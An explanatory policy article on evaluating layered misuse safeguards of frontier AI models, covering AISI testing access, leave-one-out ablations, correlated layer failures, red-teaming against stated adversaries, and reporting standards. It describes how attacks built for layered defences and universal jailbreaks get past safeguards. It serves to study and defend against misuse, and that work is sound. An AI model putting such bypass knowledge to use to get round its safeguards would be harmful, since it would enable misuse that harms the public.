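A government institute needs the developer's agreement to test a model with individual safeguards switched off, and in September 2026 that agreement became less certain for AISI. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving the institute access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time AISI had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

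Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes an unnamed US official saying this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to Astra, unless US authorities had already reviewed the model.

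The restriction seems to have been brief. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cited reports in The Telegraph on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision. The next day, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and that the work would test safeguards as well as identify risks. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that the announcement did not name all the models, so it is unclear whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1. Testing a finished product does not require switching off individual safeguards, and the announcement did not specify whether the developers would again let AISI do so, as OpenAI had in 2025.

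## Which claims about layered safeguards the tests can support

A developer that has let AISI or others attack its layered safeguards will want to tell customers and regulators what the results mean. It could make five different claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

| Claim | Test it needs | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| This layer blocks misuse | The layer alone and the undefended arm, on the same requests | As many breaches with the layer on as with it off |
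| No single layer is indispensable | A leave-one-out test for every layer | One layer whose removal pushes the breach rate above a stated limit |
| The layers fail independently | Every layer's verdict on the same harmful requests | Clearly more or fewer joint misses than the multiplication rule predicts |
| The assembled system resists a stated adversary | An attack on the whole stack with at least that adversary's skill and resources | Harmful answers at a cost the adversary would pay |
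| This still holds after an update | The same tests, plus new attacks, on the new version | The new version fails where the old one passed |

### Claims about a single layer

Tests can most easily support the claim that a layer blocks misuse. But a favourable result doesn't show that the layer adds anything to the rest of the stack, since another layer may catch the same requests. The layer may also do much worse against another kind of attack. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a safeguard's strength depends on the particular combination of stack, adversary and guarded model. A developer who claims that a layer works should therefore name all three.

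Refuting the claim that a layer adds protection takes many requests. A layer that stops one in 100 otherwise successful attacks has a 37% chance of stopping none of the first 100. If a tester sends 100 such attacks and the layer stops none, the tester can be 95% confident that it stops fewer than about 3% of similar attacks. This result refutes a claim that the layer makes a large difference, but doesn't rule out a small one.

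### Why one failure outweighs many passes

The claim that "no single layer is indispensable" has a definite meaning only once the developer sets a limit on the breach rate, because removing almost any useful layer adds some breaches. In the worked example with 1,000 harmful requests, the full stack allowed 25 breaches. It allowed 30 without the input filter, 40 without the output classifier and 50 without refusal training. If the limit is 5%, the stack passes all three leave-one-out tests. If the limit is 4%, the claim fails because the stack exceeds the limit without refusal training, even though it passes the other two tests.

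The claim covers every layer and every attack that the developer means to withstand, so one exception refutes it. Passed tests support it only for the adversaries and requests that the testers tried. If the testers used prompts from public collections, prompts written for the reduced stack could still refute it. Leave-one-out tests also don't measure what happens when two layers fail at once, which raises the number of breaches to 300 in the example.

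A failed test refutes a claim only if the test is sound. If the true breach rate without refusal training were exactly 4%, a sample of 1,000 requests would contain 50 or more breaches about one time in 15, so a careful tester would repeat the test with more requests. If the tester removed a layer by making it fail open, as in one of the BARBICAN tests, the extra breaches don't refute the claim for a system that fails closed.

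Developers have a reason to publish selectively because one failed test outweighs many passes. Ten published passes are weak evidence if an eleventh test failed and the developer didn't disclose it. Readers therefore need to know how many combinations the developer tested, as well as how many passed.

### Independence, and why multiplying single-layer results goes wrong

Tests can refute the assumption that particular safeguards fail independently. If layers tested on the same requests miss clearly more of them together than they would if their failures were independent, the assumption is false for those layers. Advice to stack safeguards often relies on this assumption. For example, Alotaibi and Ahmed cite a 2025 paper by Verma and colleagues that recommends stacking because different defences are unlikely to make the same mistakes.

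Finding no surplus is weaker evidence than finding one. The sample may be too small to reveal a surplus, as in Yang's comparison of rules and AI judges. Even a precise result doesn't cover prompts written to beat every layer, or shared causes of failure that were inactive during the test.

Suppose three layers can only block requests, and each misses 10% of the same set of harmful requests when tested alone. Together they could miss anywhere from 0% to 10% of that set. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.1%, but this assumes that the layers' misses are independent. To narrow the range, the tester needs to know which requests each layer missed. If the tester attacked each layer with different prompts, the joint miss rate could even exceed 10%, because an attack on the whole stack may find prompts that the separate attacks did not. Measured stacks have let through more attacks than expected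 from their single-layer results.

In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, AISI accepts that evaluating all safeguards at once is often impractical, and suggests testing components separately and then combining the results. In the safety case it refers to, by Clymer and colleagues, the developer tests refusal training and both classifiers together, then adds the time penalty for bans. This avoids multiplying miss rates, which would assume that the classifiers and refusal training fail independently.

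Dung and Mai looked for shared failures among seven techniques for aligning AI systems, rather than among misuse filters. Two of the techniques are training on human feedback and having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. Dung and Mai checked the techniques against seven conditions under which they might fail. One condition is that developers are unwilling to make sacrifices for safety, such as accepting a less capable system. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the techniques share many failure modes, though with notable variation between techniques.

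Their analysis is theoretical and leaves out monitoring and adversarial testing, which are closer to misuse safeguards, so it gives no estimate of how often an input filter and an output classifier fail together. Their advice on research priorities applies better to these safeguards. They argue that a less reliable technique can deserve more research than a more reliable one if it fails under different conditions. Yang's rule layer fits that pattern, since it missed more actions than most of the judges, but adding it to a judge helped more than adding a second judge.

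### Resisting a stated adversary

Only an attack on the assembled system can directly support a claim about what that system withstands. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) argue for testing at this level, with realistic adversaries, in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*. They also want testers to prioritise clear product safety specifications over abstract ethical principles, which makes it easier to agree on what counts as a breach.

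The developer has to describe the adversary precisely enough for a test to prove the claim wrong. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Their red team should be more competent on average than these novices and have at least the same resources, including any jailbreaks that a novice could find online or buy. If the team gets the harmful answers at a cost that novices would pay, the claim fails. If it fails to get them despite a serious effort, there is some reason to think that novices would fail too. A claim about well-funded criminal groups would need a separate test.

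McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, measured a breach rate of 0% for standard attacks on a layered pipeline and 71% for an attack designed for layered defences. They built the pipeline from open models and set its thresholds so that it refused 15% of benign requests, a rate they consider impractically high for most products. Such strict thresholds favoured the defence, so leniency is unlikely to explain the 71%.

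The result shows that a rate of zero can be weak evidence of security when testers choose attacks that take no account of the layers, but it doesn't show that commercial stacks would fail as often. McKenzie and colleagues also warn that a time-limited exercise with human attackers could severely overestimate a system's security. A developer can reduce that risk by giving attackers more time and knowledge of the stack, but can't rule out a method that nobody has thought of yet.

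A favourable result for the whole system also doesn't show which layers produced it, so a developer who wants to claim that the system both resists misuse and has defence in depth needs the leave-one-out tests as well.

### What correlated layers can still do

Even if the tests don't support a claim that its layers are independent, a developer can still have good reason to keep them. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a correlated second layer helps whenever it blocks anything the first lets through, as the output classifier does in the worked example.

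Layers can also make misuse more expensive without making it impossible. Suppose an attacker needs *r* answers and could get *Q* a day without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues let *E*(*r*) be the extra days that the attacker spends evading the safeguards. If *p*(*t*) is the probability of success after *t* days, then

*p* with safeguards (*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p* without safeguards (*r*/*Q*).

An attacker who gets the same answers has the same chance of success, but the safeguards make the answers take longer to get, so some people give up first. In the earlier example of a novice who needed 60 answers, the safeguards lengthened the work from 20 days to 50. If half of all attackers would persist for 20 days but only a tenth would persist for 50, the safeguards prevent four fifths of the attempts that would otherwise have got all the answers, even though anyone who persists for the full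 50 days still gets them.

Two layers that mostly miss the same prompts can still add to the time an attacker needs to find a working prompt, as long as some prompts that beat one layer fail against the other. This benefit shrinks when people share what works, because later attackers can easily find a universal jailbreak instead of spending time developing one.

Even then, the developer may have time to respond. Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards, so that the assistant behaves like a helpful-only model. With their example figures, the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable threshold, because novices need a long time to carry out the kind of attack modelled. The hypothetical developer had committed to fixing the safeguards or restricting access within one month.

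The three-month figure depends on invented inputs, and Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They leave open how to handle misuse that needs only a few requests or a few days, for which a month would be far too slow. For slower kinds of misuse, layered safeguards that delay attackers and alert the developer can be worth having even if they fail under sustained attack.

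### After an update

A test result applies to the versions that the testers attacked and may not hold for later ones. In SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, an early variant had a fault in its refusals that earlier models did not have. Changes to a threshold, a written policy or the rules for approved accounts can matter as much as a new model.

Repeating all the tests after every change would be slow. If a developer changes only an input filter, and every layer can only block, the developer can run the stored requests through the new filter and use the old logs to recalculate the results for every combination of layers. The developer still has to repeat the tests with an adaptive adversary, because the adversary would respond to the new filter.

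Old attacks become less informative with each round because developers train their safeguards on them. Clymer and colleagues limit this problem by training on the red team's prompts only through the patching process that would also pick up jailbreaks from ordinary users.

The claim can also become false without any update. More people attack a system after release than before it, and they share methods. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps its red team working for as long as the model is available, and lets the team search for jailbreaks that users have found.

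### What AISI, the EU and developers ask for

None of the official provisions described here tells a developer to switch off one layer and attack the rest. The closest is AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which recommends five steps: state what the safeguards must achieve, describe them, gather evidence that they are sufficient, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan justify the requirements. For the evidence, AISI suggests attacking "either all safeguards combined or individual components", so a developer could follow the principles without running any leave-one-out tests. AISI also wants third parties to gather the evidence or assess it.

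In the example safety case, the main test suspends account bans but leaves the classifiers and refusal training in place, and the simulation of a universal jailbreak removes all the safeguards at once. The argument would be stronger if the developer also tested what happens when one classifier fails, since that is probably more common than all the safeguards failing together.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for these models. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to fully assess systemic risks before they put a model on the market. They must also review their safety framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer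 adequate, for example because safeguards have become materially less effective.

The chapter applies to models, not complete AI systems, but according to its recitals, signatories should also consider the surrounding software where they can reasonably foresee it. This matters for layered safeguards because filters and account controls are outside the model.

Other provisions would make an ablation easier to run. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the code requires developers to have independent evaluators assess their models, unless a model is already proven comparably safe or no suitable evaluator can be found. Developers must give these evaluators adequate access, which can include the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations. An evaluator could use such a version instead of removing refusal training. The institute's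 *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) adds that tests must match the capabilities of potential misusers. Both provisions help evaluators find out what a model can do, but neither requires them to restore the safeguards and remove them one by one.

AI companies set further expectations for themselves in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that new laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold companies to account, so their wording can have legal effects. Companies also revise their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compared five companies' frameworks with the EU code in November 2025, and Anthropic has since replaced the version it used.

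McKenzie and colleagues find that defence in depth is a common theme in the safety plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind aims to justify releases with safety cases. For a dangerous model, the safety case would have to rest on the model's safeguards. But a company can commit to several layers, and even to proving that they are sufficient together, without committing to test each one separately.

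In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, the blog AI Lab Watch considered OpenAI's and Anthropic's published evidence for their biological safeguards decent, but not a full safety case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes no claim about the best combination of safeguards in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), because researchers are still working out how to measure how well safeguards resist new attacks.

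*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, concludes that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work. It finds that current evaluations largely focus on safeguards in the model and neglect other parts of the stack, including access controls and monitoring after release. The industry has no common rule requiring companies to test a stack with a layer missing, though individual companies may have stricter internal rules.

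### What a report of the tests should state

Reporting standards are more developed for capability tests. In *STREAM*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to develop a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, starting with chemical and biological benchmarks. They want developers to disclose what a test measures, how they ran it and how the results affected their decisions. A report on an ablation needs the same information, plus details that matter only when layers are switched off.

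| Item | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Which layers were enforcing, in shadow mode or off, their thresholds, and what the system did with a missing layer's inputs |
| Versions | The exact model, classifiers and written policy, with the dates of the test |
| Adversary | The attackers' skill, their knowledge of the safeguards, the feedback they received, and whether they risked a ban |
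| Effort | Hours, attempts and computing budget for each combination, including the cost of each successful attack |
| Sample size | Distinct harmful requests, breaches and margins of error, for every combination tested |
| False refusals | The rate for each combination, and where the harmless requests came from |

The GovAI report also calls for separate results for each main way a company offers a model, because safeguards may be weaker for approved users than for the public. It recommends breaking the results down by type of biological risk, and reporting both how easily attackers bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs for them afterwards. Measuring performance distinguishes a bypass that yields a vague answer from one that yields a useful answer.

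Publishing all this could help attackers choose a target. AISI accepts that some details are commercially sensitive and suggests that developers share their full justification with relevant third parties and perhaps publish a redacted version. A company could withhold the exact thresholds and successful prompts but publish how much effort the attackers made, the number of breaches and the number of combinations tested.

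Unlike a claim of "robust, multi-layered protection", this invented example gives other testers something to check: "With the input filter bypassed and all other layers on, five experienced testers who knew how the safeguards worked spent 200 hours on 300 different harmful requests. They obtained harmful answers to three, a breach rate of 1% with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 2.9%. The same configuration refused 40 of 5,000 harmless requests from ordinary users."
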